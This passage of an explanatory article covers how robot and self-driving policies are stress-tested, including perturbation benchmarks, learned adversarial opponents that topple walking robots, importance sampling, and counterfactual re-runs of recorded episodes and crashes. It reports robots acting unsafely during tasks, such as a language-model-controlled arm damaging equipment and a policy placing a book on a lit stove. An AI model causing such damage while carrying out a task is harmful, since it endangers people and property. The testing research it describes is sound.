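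Every policy did worse with the event, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. MolmoAct2, which had the highest success rate with the event, dropped from 80.3% to 66.9%. It succeeded without the event but failed with it in 1,336 pairs, and the reverse happened in 264. SmolVLA had the smallest drop but was not the most robust, because it succeeded in only 26.1% of episodes without an event, and more than half of those successes became failures when the event was added.

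The timing of a change matters as well as its size. Zhang and colleagues compared a camera shift at the start of an episode with the same shift partway through:

| | No shift | Shift at the start | Shift partway |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 68.2% | 1.3% | 12.4% |
| π₀.₅ | 79.5% | 51.3% | 55.3% |
| HiMem-WAM | 72.5% | 68.8% | 72.6% |

A shift partway through the episode was generally less harmful than one at the start, probably because the robot had already made progress with a familiar view. But in 84 cases across the three policies, the robot succeeded when the shift came at the start and failed when it came partway through. A curve for changes made before the episode therefore can't replace a curve for changes made during it.

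The delay between observations doesn't fully explain the failures after an event. The team varied how many actions four of the policies carried out before observing again, but no setting removed the loss.

### Pushing a walking robot

Roboticists have disturbed physical robots for decades, often by shoving them, kicking them or poking them with hockey sticks. Nobody can repeat a kick exactly, and someone watching a video of it can't easily judge how hard it was. In *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor*, Weng, Castillo and colleagues (2023) instead used compressed air to drive a 6.4 kg ram in a straight line into the robot's torso, at a speed the tester can set to within 0.1 metres per second.

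A blow is described by its momentum, which is mass times speed, rather than its force, because the force depends partly on how the robot reacts. A ram carrying 26.4 kg·m/s exerts an average force of 1,320 newtons if the robot stops it in 0.02 seconds, but 660 newtons if the robot gives way and takes 0.04 seconds. A test that applied equal forces to two robots therefore wouldn't necessarily give them equal blows.

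The team struck a humanoid robot called Digit with a ram 36 times while it walked on the spot under one of three control programs. The best program withstood a blow of about 26.4 kg·m/s, roughly the average for an Olympic boxer's straight punch. Harder blows did not always have worse results. Under one program, the robot fell when the ram hit it at 3.89 metres per second but recovered at 4.23. Under another, it recovered at 3.214 but fell at the nearly identical speed of 3.216.

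Whether the robot recovers may depend on where its feet are when the ram hits, which Weng and colleagues recorded but chose not to control. One recovery from a hard blow therefore doesn't show that the robot would survive every gentler one, which is the assumption behind a proof-load test. A tester needs many blows at each speed to get a useful curve of outcomes against speed, and the team had only 9 to 14 for each program across all speeds.

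### Starting only from successes

The result can also depend on which episodes a tester chooses to perturb. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's general-purpose language model GPT-6 Astra to control a simulated two-armed robot, without training the model to do this. It succeeded at picking up a named object in 42 of 50 episodes. The team then took eight layouts that the model had solved and changed what it saw or how the robot moved.

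Astra succeeded in all eight layouts with the images upside down, and in six with the images mirrored or the head camera off. It succeeded in four when the directions of the robot's coordinates were reversed, and in three when it had only one wrist camera or when every movement landed about 10 cm off target.

The unperturbed score is 8 out of 8 because the team chose layouts that Astra had already solved, so, as they point out, a perturbation can only lower the count. Some of the drop may be luck. If Astra had the same 84% chance on every layout, repeating the eight successful episodes with nothing changed would produce about 6.7 successes on average, and six or fewer 37% of the time. The drop to six with mirrored images could therefore easily be luck. A drop to three is much harder to explain by luck, since it would happen less than once in 200 such repeats. If the eight layouts are easy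 and Astra always solves them, luck explains none of the drops. Running the eight layouts again without a perturbation would help distinguish these possibilities.

Choosing only layouts where the policy succeeded also rules out compensated successes, because there are no failures for a perturbation to turn into successes. The simplest remedy is to choose the layouts without looking at the results, as LIBERO-CTRL and LIBERO-MAX did.

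### Who chooses the changes

A perturbation curve depends on the severity scale chosen for it. LIBERO-Plus bases its five difficulty levels on how often four existing models failed, so a different kind of policy might do well on a "level 5" change. LIBERO-CTRL uses physical units, which are easier to compare with a real kitchen, but there is no natural way to say how many degrees of camera movement equal a doubling of the light. UniVLA's 3.8% and 88.8% show that it usually failed under these camera changes and usually succeeded under these lighting changes, but a different scale could have narrowed the gap.

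Overall scores also depend on the mix of changes. OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6% overall on LIBERO-Plus. A factory with a fixed camera and a fixed starting pose for the arm could ignore the camera and starting-pose categories, and the policy averages about 82% over the other five. *RoboSeed* also cautions that the categories differ in difficulty.

Once a benchmark is public, developers can train on the same kinds of change. Fei and colleagues did this with over 20,000 simulated demonstrations. One version of OpenVLA-OFT raised its score from 55.6% to 92.8% under camera changes, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% for different starting poses. Such training can make a policy more robust, but the new score is weaker evidence about changes the benchmark's designers didn't think of.

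The changes may also be unrealistic. LIBERO-Plus places cameras at up to twice their original distance, which could happen if somebody reinstalls the robot but not if somebody bumps the table. Weng and colleagues object that simulated pushes often keep the same direction as the robot's body turns, which a real push wouldn't do.

Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2024), in *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies*, suggest drawing test cases at random and then making small, deliberate changes to each one. This lets a tester estimate both ordinary performance and sensitivity to changes, with less rearranging of furniture or objects. In their simulated block-pushing task, they changed the instruction from pushing a block right to pushing it left, and the policy still pushed it right. They criticise demonstrations that only vary a convenient scene, because these don't represent the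 range of situations the robot is supposed to handle.

Anwar and colleagues note that performance in simulation often correlates with performance on hardware but doesn't guarantee it. A simulator can reproduce the geometry of a moved camera quite accurately, so a collapse like UniVLA's is a good reason to expect trouble on a real arm. A simulated margin for cup weight is less trustworthy because it depends on friction and on how soft fingertips deform, which are harder to model. An engineer could use simulation to find which changes matter most, then measure the curves for those few changes on the physical robot.

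Those measurements can be expensive because the tester is deliberately looking for the point where the robot fails. Weng and colleagues put foam on the Digit robot and the ram, attached the robot loosely to an overhead rail, and stopped testing a program after two falls in a row. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had planned a full set of hardware trials for Astra but halted them after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe commands, some of which damaged the equipment.

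## What can a search for failures find that random tests miss?

In a perturbation test, a person decides what to change and by how much. This works well if many of the possible disturbances make the robot fail, but badly if only a few precisely timed ones do. Suppose a walking robot falls only if 20 pushes in a row each come from the worst of four directions. Random pushes would match that sequence about once in a trillion (4²⁰) attempts. But if the worst direction is always the one that tilts the robot most, a tester using a simulator could try all four directions for the first push, keep the one that tilts the robot most, and repeat this for each later push, finding the whole sequence in 80 tries.

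An adversarial search automates this by using optimisation to look for disturbances, within set limits, that make the policy fail. Roboticists also call it red-teaming, after the military practice of having one team play the enemy.

### Training an opponent

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, ran such searches against the controllers of four-legged walking robots. The method has three steps:

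1. Set realistic limits on the disturbances.
2. Train a second neural network, the opponent, to make the robot fall within those limits.
3. Shrink the limits until the opponent can no longer do it.

The limits on disturbances matter because a force of 10,000 newtons would knock over a 50 kg robot under any controller, so the fall wouldn't expose a weakness in the one being tested. Shi and colleagues based their limits on experience with robots in the field. They allowed three kinds of disturbance: pushes, errors in the robot's estimate of its own orientation, and hostile commands for walking and turning speed. They also limited how quickly some of these could change.

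The opponent receives information about the robot's state and chooses the next disturbance. It learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and its reward at each moment is

r = −(1 if the robot hasn't failed) + c₁·g_z + c₂·(ω_x² + ω_y²) + c₃·Σ max(0, |τ_j|/τ_lim,j − 1)

Here g_z is −1 when the robot stands upright and rises as it tips over, ω_x and ω_y are the speeds at which its body rolls and pitches, and τ_j is the torque at joint j, which counts only when it exceeds a limit. The first term rewards a quick fall. The others give the opponent partial credit for making the robot tilt, shake or exceed a torque limit, so the opponent can improve before it has caused any falls. Without the torque term, training took 720 rounds instead of 240.

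An opponent trained on this reward alone tends to switch abruptly between the largest disturbances in opposite directions, which real sensor errors rarely do. The team therefore added a penalty that keeps the opponent's output smooth.

The smallest disturbance that a search finds to cause a failure is only an upper bound on the robot's true margin, which is the smallest disturbance that can make it fail. If a 60-newton push topples the robot, the margin could still be 5 newtons, because a better search might find a weaker push that also topples it.

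### No falls in 1,000 trials, and a fall every time

Shi and colleagues first tested a simple simulated controller that walks without a camera or any other view of the ground. They told the robot to walk forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second and allowed pushes of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. They compared the opponent with four standard tests:

- a constant push of random size and direction
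- random pushes that change every two seconds
- pushes of maximum strength in random directions, also changing every two seconds
- a random impact lasting 0.2 seconds

None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The learned opponent made the robot fall every time.

Both results can be correct because they measure different things. Let F(d) be the chance that the robot falls under disturbance d, and P(d) how often the random test draws d. The standard tests estimate an average, and the search looks for a maximum:

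average = Σ P(d)·F(d)

worst case = max F(d)

If one sequence of pushes in a trillion always topples the robot and the others never do, the average chance of a fall is 10⁻¹² and the worst-case chance is 1. By the rule of three, 1,000 random trials without a fall show that the average chance for that kind of push is probably below 0.3%, but they put no limit on the worst case.

The comparison also favoured the opponent, which could change its push at every control step and react to the robot's movements. The standard trials would never have included the sequences of pushes it used, however many were run. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, made a closer comparison on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid by giving random disturbances and a learned opponent the same limits. Policies trained to cope with random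 disturbances succeeded in 94.4% of runs with those disturbances and in none against the opponent.

One such search trains an opponent to disturb the robot but penalizes the opponent for every moment it interferes, so it learns to attack when the robot is vulnerable. In one simulated run, the opponent left the robot alone on flat ground, then used a few disturbances to make it fall just as it was about to climb some stairs. A random test spreads its disturbances over the whole walk, so it will usually miss such a moment.

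People aren't much better at finding these weaknesses by hand. Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simple controller with joysticks for five minutes each. The volunteers could push the robot and interfere with its sideways and turning commands. Three of them made it fall, with attacks that took 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average. An opponent limited to five changes a second, and without information about the robot's joints, needed 1.38 seconds. This comparison isn't entirely fair either, because the opponent had trained against that controller and the volunteers had only five minutes. But it suggests that an engineer who tries for a while to knock a robot over and fails has learned little about its worst case.

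### A controller that had proved itself in the field

The team then attacked a much stronger controller, which rarely failed in the real world. The winners of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in underground environments, had used it. The disturbances were now limited to 3 degrees of error in the robot's estimate of its orientation, 0.5 metres per second and 0.5 radians per second for the commands, and 15 newtons on the feet, about the weight of a 1.5 kg bag of flour. Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds.

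The 3-degree limit is realistic. When the team checked the robot's own estimate against motion capture, the errors reached almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor, and such errors tend to be larger on rough or slippery ground.

With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees and hostile commands, the controller lost its balance both in simulation and on the real robot. When the team scaled the same errors down to at most 2 degrees, the controller withstood the attack in both. The first result shows that the controller's margin for orientation error under such commands is no more than 3 degrees. The 2-degree result is weaker evidence because an opponent trained specifically for errors of that size might have succeeded.

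Any two of the three kinds of disturbance were enough to cause a failure when combined, but no single kind was. In simulation, the same method also found weaknesses in a conventional controller, which plans its movements with an explicit physical model, so such weaknesses aren't unique to neural networks.

The test on the real robot included no pushes, because the team couldn't reproduce the simulated forces accurately. The team ran it on flat ground for safety and stopped it before the robot hit the floor. The robot could do worse on uneven ground. In simulation, an opponent with information about the terrain turned the robot, walked it to the edge of some stairs and used them to topple it.

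### Retraining and attacking again

A search also produces examples that engineers can train on. Shi and colleagues retrained the competition controller in simulation, with the opponent replacing the usual random disturbances 5% of the time. They then trained new opponents against the retrained controller. Even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, these opponents failed to topple it in simulation or on the real robot, which a person was also disturbing. The controller still followed speed commands about as well as before.

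Retraining may fix only the weakness that the search found. In an earlier experiment, the team retrained the simple controller against an opponent that could push sideways in only one direction. A new opponent that could push in both directions made the robot fall again, mostly with pushes from the other side. An engineer therefore has to repeat the search after each round of retraining, ideally with an opponent that can do things the last one couldn't.

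To compare controllers, Shi and colleagues trained opponents over a range of force limits and gave them the current limit as an input. They then lowered the limit until each robot withstood the attack. This method is better than scaling down a single attack because the opponent can adapt to the smaller limit. A walking policy trained with random pushes withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, and retraining it against an opponent helped further.

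### Searches on robot arms

Since 2024, researchers have applied such searches to policies that handle objects, where the shape of an object or the height of a table can matter more than a push. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for object shapes that make a policy fail. Its program moves selected points on an object's surface, simulates the robot with each altered shape, keeps the shapes that cause the most failures, and alters those again.

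They 3D-printed two of the resulting plugs and had a real arm try to insert each one 40 times. The arm's success rate was 90% with the original plug, 22.5% with one altered plug and 55% with the other. After they retrained a separate copy of the policy on each altered shape in simulation, the rates rose to 90% and 82.5%. This shows engineers can fix a known weakness, but each copy was tested on the shape it had trained on, so the results are little evidence of how well it would handle other shapes.

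In a simulated grasping test with 22 objects, random changes to the objects' shapes lowered the success rate almost as much as changes found by a search. Relative to its original level, the success rate fell by an average of 76.3% with the search and 65.1% with random changes. A search is most useful when failures are rare, but they were common among these altered shapes, so random testing found many too.

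Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, try to predict failures without running the robot in the new conditions. They use an image generator to edit photographs from the start of ordinary episodes, for example by changing the lighting or adding a person beside the table. They then measure how far the policy's internal response to each edited image is from its responses to familiar ones. The predicted success rate is

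1 − (share of edited images with an unusual response)

where the threshold for "unusual" is set so that the formula gives the right answer under ordinary conditions.

More than 500 trials on a real arm tested the predictions for two policies and twelve changes. The average error was 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would matter more than having a person stand nearby. The height change reduced one policy's success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made little difference. The method can't detect changes that don't show up in an image, such as a heavier cup, and it covers only the changes on a list that people wrote.

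Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, describe a newer method that looks for many different failures at once. It searches over 25 numbers that describe a simulated scene, including object positions, camera angle, lighting and colours, and sorts the scenes into a grid by the policy's internal activity at the start of the episode. The search's score counts only the highest failure rate in each cell, so finding the same weakness again in a slightly different scene does not raise it. They report that retraining the policy on its own successes in the difficult scenes makes it more robust than retraining with either of two simpler methods.

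The search gives no credit for scenes where all four attempts fail, because it also needs successes to train on. This helps exclude impossible tasks, from which an engineer would learn nothing about the policy, but it also misses some serious weaknesses. A policy that succeeds in 10% of attempts in a scene would fail all four about 66% of the time, and the search would then score that scene as harmless.

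*RedVLA* (2026) looks for dangerous behaviour as well as unfinished tasks. In one example, a robot told to open the middle layer of a drawer unit pushed against the open bottom drawer with more than 100 newtons. In another, it turned on a stove and put a book on the burner. A success rate would not show either danger because it counts both episodes simply as failures.

### From failures to a probability

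A search can show that a robot sometimes fails without showing how often. Importance sampling can connect the two. The tester deliberately runs more of the dangerous episodes, then gives each one less weight to make up for it. If P(s) is how often condition s occurs in ordinary use, Q(s) how often it occurs in the test, and F(s) the policy's chance of failing, then

P(failure) = Σ P(s)·F(s) = Σ Q(s)·[P(s)/Q(s)]·F(s)

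The fraction P(s)/Q(s) is the weight.

Suppose the kitchen counter is wet in 1 in 1,000 ordinary episodes, and the arm drops half the cups on a wet counter and none on a dry one. Instead of waiting for wet counters to come up, the tester flips a coin before each of 1,000 episodes and wets the counter if it lands heads:

| Counter | Ordinary share | Test share | Weight | Episodes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
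| Wet | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 500 | 250 |
| Dry | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 | 500 | 0 |

The estimated failure rate is

(250 × 0.002 + 0 × 1.998)/1,000 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000. Ordinary testing would need about 670,000 episodes to measure it as precisely.

That saving depends on the arm never failing on a dry counter, which the tester doesn't know. The 500 dry successes show only that the failure rate there is probably below 0.6%, which is 12 times the estimated overall failure rate of 0.05%. A single dry failure would raise that estimate to 0.25%. Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed to measure failures where the tester already knows to look, but it doesn't much reduce the number needed to rule out failures elsewhere.

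The test must also include every condition in which the policy can fail, as *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) points out. An opponent that always makes the same choice in the same situation breaks this rule, so its success rate can't be converted into a probability of failure. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which applies the method to language models, starts with a broad distribution and repeatedly shifts it towards the failures it finds, while still drawing some cases from the ordinary distribution. If a tenth of the episodes are ordinary, no weight can exceed 10, which limits how much one unexpected failure can distort the estimate.

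Disturbances that continue throughout an episode are harder to handle. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, give the weight of a whole episode as the product of the weights at each step:

W = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_H

If each push is twice as likely in the test as in ordinary use, an episode with 50 pushes has a weight of 0.5⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. A few episodes with much larger weights can then determine almost the whole estimate.

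Feng, Sun and colleagues reduced this problem in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023) by interfering only at critical moments. The cars around the self-driving car mostly drive as people do. When a dangerous situation is developing, a trained network makes a hostile manoeuvre more likely than it would be in real traffic, and the team reweights the results to correct for this. A run's weight is the product of the weights at each moment, and since the weight is 1 at every ordinary moment, only a few factors affect the product. They tested a real car on physical tracks with simulated traffic and report that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing. The result still depends on how accurately the model of ordinary traffic describes what drivers do.

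Adaptive stress testing answers a slightly different question, which is how the system is most likely to fail. The searcher gets a reward for causing a failure and pays a penalty for using improbable disturbances. In its simplest form, it looks for the sequence that ends in failure and has the highest value of

log P(d₁) + log P(d₂) + … + log P(d_H)

Suppose a robot falls after three moderate pushes, each with a probability of 1 in 10, or after one violent push with a probability of 1 in 100,000. If the moderate pushes are independent, the probability of all three is 1 in 1,000, so the search should report that sequence first. The total chance of a fall is at least 1 in 1,000, since the robot may fall in other ways too. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues used the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) to look for pedestrian movements that could make a self-driving car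 crash.

### Would it ever happen?

A sceptical engineer might say that the attack on the competition controller is too contrived to matter. Each orientation error was small enough to be realistic, but that doesn't make the whole sequence realistic. In operation, sensor errors aren't chosen to combine with an operator's commands and topple the robot. Shi and colleagues call the risk of such failures in operation "non-negligible" but don't estimate how likely they are.

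I think this objection is right about the success rate, which a single contrived failure barely affects. It applies less to a claim about the margin, which describes the disturbances the robot can withstand, however rare they are. An engineer can also check how contrived a failure is by rerunning the episode several times with slightly different disturbances. If the robot still falls most of the time, many similar sequences are dangerous, and one of them is more likely to occur by chance. The result on the real robot is some evidence that similar sequences are dangerous too, since a physical robot never matches its simulation exactly.

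Fixing contrived failures also appears to help with ordinary ones. The original competition controller quickly lost its balance on a wet whiteboard, while the retrained one coped better with the whiteboard and a soft mattress. Zhang, Cao and colleagues had a real humanoid walk over slopes, stairs, gravel, sand and grass, 20 times each. A policy trained with random disturbances succeeded in 64 of the 100 trials, and one trained against an opponent succeeded in 90. These tests didn't include the attack itself, so they show that the training helped but don't measure how well the real robot would resist an opponent.

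### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no failures might mean that the robot is robust or that the search method is weak. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, looked for changes in joint strength that would disrupt two simulated robots. Their best method found damaging changes for a four-legged robot, but none of their three methods found any for a humanoid, and they concluded that the humanoid was robust. They considered only changes that stay constant throughout a run, so their result doesn't show what would happen if a joint weakened just as the robot put its weight on it.

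A small change to the opponent's reward can reverse the result of a search, even under the same limits. When Shi and colleagues rewarded the opponent just for reducing the robot's training reward, it failed to topple the robot, apparently because it learned to make the robot walk badly instead. If they had tried only that version, they might have concluded that the controller was safe.

A search that finds no serious weakness is still evidence that there isn't one, if the search is good enough at finding them. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that a controller has a serious weakness within the search limits. If the search would find such a weakness 80% of the time, finding nothing reduces that chance to about 17%. If it would find one only 10% of the time, the chance drops only to about 47%.

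Engineers can estimate a searcher's strength by testing it on a controller with a weakness they already know about. Shi and colleagues did something like this when they trained a controller without any sideways pushes. Their searcher found that the controller was vulnerable to pushes to the left, and after they retrained it, a second searcher found the same problem with pushes to the right. If a searcher misses a known weakness, nobody should be reassured when it finds no others, and even a searcher that finds the known weakness may miss subtler ones.

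Even the strongest search cannot put a lower bound on the margin, but a proof can. If a search finds a 60-newton push that topples a robot, and a proof shows that no push below 20 newtons can topple it, the margin is between 20 and 60 newtons, assuming that the model used in the proof is accurate.

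## Can a recorded episode be re-run to ask what would have happened?

An engineer with an accurate model of a robot and its surroundings can also use it to revisit a past episode. Suppose the kitchen arm shelved a cup yesterday, and its owner asks whether the arm would still have done so if somebody had bumped it halfway through. The engineer cannot repeat yesterday's episode, but can try to rebuild it in a simulator, add the bump, and see what the simulated arm does. Researchers call this counterfactual simulation.

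### Infer, change, run

The method has three steps, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl named abduction, action and prediction:

1. Infer from the recording whatever affected the episode but isn't in the log, such as the weight of the cup, the friction of the fingertips and any random numbers the policy drew.
2. Change one thing, for example by adding a 20-newton push at second six, and leave everything else as it was.
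3. Run the policy forward in closed loop, so that it receives new simulated images after the push and chooses new actions.

Until second six, the re-run should match the recording.

The closed loop matters because replaying the recorded motor commands, as the playback policy does, would test the commands and not the camera-guided policy.

Re-running an episode is also different from simulating a fresh one. Suppose 8% of cups are damp and 2% are oily. The arm's usual light grip drops all of these cups and no others, while a firm grip would drop only the oily ones. In a fresh random episode, the firm grip has a 2% chance of dropping the cup, which is the figure a buyer needs when choosing a grip. If a recording shows the arm dropping a cup with the light grip, that cup must have been damp or oily, so there is a 20% chance that it was oily and that the firm grip would have dropped it too. Somebody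 asking whether the light grip was to blame for this broken cup needs this second figure.

Before trusting any answer, the engineer should re-run the episode with nothing changed. If the simulated arm drops a cup that the real arm put on the shelf, something in the simulator is wrong, and a drop in the re-run with the bump wouldn't show that the bump caused it. Passing this check isn't enough, because a simulator with the wrong values can still reproduce the recording.

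### What the recording leaves open

In the grasp example, the log showed that the friction coefficient μ was at least 0.446, but not how much higher it was. A simulator needs an exact value. Every value from 0.446 upwards reproduces the recording, so the engineer should run the simulation across that range and report how the answer varies.

Suppose that no plausible fingertip has a μ above 1, and that the engineer wants to know what would have happened if the 500-gram cup had been lighter or heavier. With the same squeeze and a gentle lift, the answers are:

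| Weight of the cup | Friction needed to hold it | Would the arm have held it? |
|---|---|---|
| 400 grams | 0.36 | Yes |
| 600 grams | 0.535 | Only if μ was at least 0.535 |
| 1,200 grams | 1.07 | No |

So the recording can be used to answer some counterfactual questions, but it doesn't show exactly how heavy a cup the grip could have held. That limit is between 500 and about 1,120 grams, so the margin above the recorded cup is between almost nothing and about 620 grams.

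An engineer can turn such a range into a probability by weighting the possible values:

P(success with the change | τ) = Σ P(u | τ) · S(u)

Here τ is the recording, u is one possible set of hidden values, and S(u) is 1 if the re-run with those values succeeds and 0 if it fails. If all values of μ between 0.2 and 1 seemed equally likely before the episode, the chance that the arm would have held the 600-gram cup is 84%. If all values between 0.4 and 0.6 seemed equally likely, it is 42%. The recording is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what the engineer believed beforehand. An engineer who leaves the simulator at a default friction of 0.8 has also assumed a value for μ, perhaps without noticing, and will conclude that the arm would certainly have held the cup.

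Evidence from outside the episode can narrow the range. If a 700-gram cup slipped from the same fingertips that morning under the same squeeze, μ was below about 0.62, and the heaviest cup they could have held was between 500 and 700 grams. Somebody could also measure the fingertips' friction directly, if they haven't worn down since.

### When the probabilities are known

Even extensive testing generally can't tell us what a new gripper setting would have done in an episode recorded with the old one. If the arm has tried to shelve thousands of cups with each setting, we know how often each outcome occurs with each setting, but not which outcome the new setting would have produced in that episode.

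Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that we can't. They were interested in medicine, where a doctor may ask whether a patient who died would have lived under another treatment. Their numerical example works just as well with a cup:

| Where the cup ends up | Old setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|
| On the floor | 25% | 0% |
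| On its side on the shelf | 25% | 25% |
| Upright, but near the edge | 30% | 25% |
| Upright, in its place | 20% | 50% |

In the recorded episode, the arm used the old setting and the cup ended up on its side. To say what the new setting would have done, the engineer needs a structural causal model, in which each outcome is a fixed function of its causes and a hidden random quantity:

outcome = f(setting, u)

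Suppose u is a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1. One possible model, A, divides that range among the outcomes in the order of the table. Another model, B, swaps the last two outcomes:

| | Model A, old | Model A, new | Model B, old | Model B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0–0.25 | never | 0–0.25 | never |
| On its side | 0.25–0.5 | 0–0.25 | 0.25–0.5 | 0–0.25 |
| Near the edge | 0.5–0.8 | 0.25–0.5 | 0.7–1 | 0.75–1 |
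| In its place | 0.8–1 | 0.5–1 | 0.5–0.7 | 0.25–0.75 |

Since the cup ended up on its side, u was between 0.25 and 0.5 in both models. With the new setting, the same u puts the cup near the edge in model A and in its place in model B. Both models give exactly the right frequencies for both settings, so no experiment with the arm could show which is correct.

The engineer therefore has to add an assumption. Oberst and Sontag propose counterfactual stability, which rules out model A's answer. The new setting made the cup less likely to end up near the edge and didn't change its chance of ending up on its side, so it would be odd if the new setting had moved this cup from its side to the edge. They also give a model that satisfies the assumption. Each outcome gets a score, equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and the outcome with the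 highest score occurs. For the recorded cup, this model gives a third answer, a 77% chance that it would still have ended up on its side and a 23% chance that it would have stood in its place. The assumption seems reasonable, but as they acknowledge, data can't test it.

The three models give different results only for single episodes. If the engineer re-ran a large random sample of recordings with the new setting, half of the cups would end up upright in their places under all three. Counterfactual simulation can therefore give a well-founded estimate of a success rate even where its answer about yesterday's cup depends partly on assumptions. The problem also disappears if the engineer knows the starting state and the policy's actions, and these fully determine what happens in the episode.

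### Controlling the policy's own randomness

That last condition is easiest to meet when the original episode also took place in a simulator, because the program can save the complete state and the engineer doesn't have to infer any of it. *RoboCasa-Shift* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used this to build matched pairs of episodes in simulated kitchens. Both episodes in a pair have the same task, objects, starting state and policy, but one has a changed camera angle, dimmer light, a displaced robot or blurred images.

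They checked whether the pairs matched. The simulated kitchens did, but the policy produced different actions from the same starting state because it draws random numbers as it generates actions. Without controlling this randomness, a comparison would have mixed its effect with the effect of the camera. They then gave both episodes the same seed, the number from which a program generates its random numbers, and the policy repeated its actions.

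The team ran NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 policy on four long tasks, including stacking bowls in a cabinet and washing lettuce. The policy succeeded in 59 of the 80 unchanged episodes. When the team turned the outside cameras by up to 2 degrees, it again succeeded in 59, but four successes had become failures and four failures had become successes. These changes cancelled out in the total, as similar changes did in LIBERO-CTRL.

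The eight changed outcomes are not enough to conclude that the camera angle itself mattered in every case. The policy's random numbers stayed the same within each pair, but once the images differ, the same numbers can lead to different actions. An episode that is close to failing may change its outcome after almost any disturbance. To judge how much the angle itself matters, it would help to re-run the episodes with the original camera angle and new seeds, and count how many outcomes change.

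Matched pairs also show at what stage of the task a change causes failures. Turning the cameras by up to 6 degrees and slightly blurring the images each lowered the success rate by 18.8 percentage points. But with the turned cameras, only 4 of the 21 new failures came before the robot had completed the first stage of its task, compared with 8 of 22 with the blur. The strongest blur turned all 59 successes into failures, and the robot didn't complete the first stage in any of them. Wang and colleagues caution that these results cover one policy and come only from simulation. The team didn't test two other policies further because they succeeded in only one and two of 40 episodes under ordinary conditions.

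### Re-running fatal crashes

Outside a simulator, the engineer has to reconstruct the original event, and researchers have gone furthest with this for road crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started from 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo runs a driverless taxi service. An engineering firm that didn't know the purpose of the study worked out how the vehicles had moved, using police reports, photographs and whatever other evidence survived. The Waymo team then replaced one driver at a time with its own software and ran the scene again. After they excluded cases with missing records, unsuitable vehicles or roads outside the service's limits, they had 72 crashes and 91 drivers to replace:

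| Driver replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one whose unexpected move began the crash | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to react | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In all three unchanged crashes, another car hit the replaced one from behind.

These results depend on several decisions about what to keep the same, and the hardest was about timing. If a driver was speeding at 20 mph over the limit when another car ran a stop sign, Waymo's software, which keeps to the limit, would have reached the junction after the other car had gone. A literal re-run would then count the crash as avoided without testing the software's reactions. To prevent this, Scanlon and colleagues shifted the simulated car's starting point so that the two cars would still meet if neither reacted. This makes the test harder, but it changes the question from whether this crash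 would have happened to how the software would have handled a conflict like it.

The other driver in each simulation carried on without braking or swerving, even if the real one had tried to avoid the crash. This usually makes the software's results worse. Other assumptions may have improved them. Most of the surrounding traffic was missing, because police files rarely describe it, so it could not block the sensors' view. The simulated sensors also performed at their average level, never unusually badly.

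The team ran every case five times and reported the worst result, but the outcomes hardly varied. This shows that the software behaved consistently in one version of each crash, but not what would have happened if the reconstruction had a car's speed or position slightly wrong. Scanlon and colleagues point out that the software only narrowly avoided some of the crashes at junctions, and that small differences could reverse those results in either direction. The finding is more secure for 20 of the 32 crashes that the software avoided when it had to react, because it avoided those 20 without braking or steering hard.

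Every case in the study was a crash, so the number of crashes could only fall. GPT-6 Astra's eight layouts have the opposite problem, because the testers chose them for the model's success in them. A fair estimate of overall safety would also need a sample of the many journeys in which people didn't crash, because the software might have crashed in some of them. This is one reason Scanlon and colleagues say that simulating human crashes isn't sufficient by itself.

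Some of the people in those crashes may also have been drunk or distracted, which would make them easy to outperform. In later simulations, Waymo put a model of an attentive human driver into the same reconstructed crashes, except those where the car was hit from behind. The modelled driver behaves as Waymo's software does until the conflict begins, so the comparison measures only how each responds to the emergency.

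### Correcting a simulator with real trials

A simulated robot never behaves exactly like the physical one, a difference called the sim-to-real gap. Part of the gap comes from images, if the simulated lighting or table texture is slightly wrong, and part comes from contact, where a small error in friction can determine whether a cup slips. A simulator can also be accurate on average but wrong about individual episodes. If it wrongly predicts failure in ten of 100 episodes and success in ten others, its overall success rate is exactly right, but its predictions are wrong for 20 of the 100 episodes.

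A few real trials can correct the average. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, do this with a method they call SureSim. The tester runs the policy in many simulated scenes, then runs it in a small number of scenes both in simulation and for real. The estimate of the real success rate is

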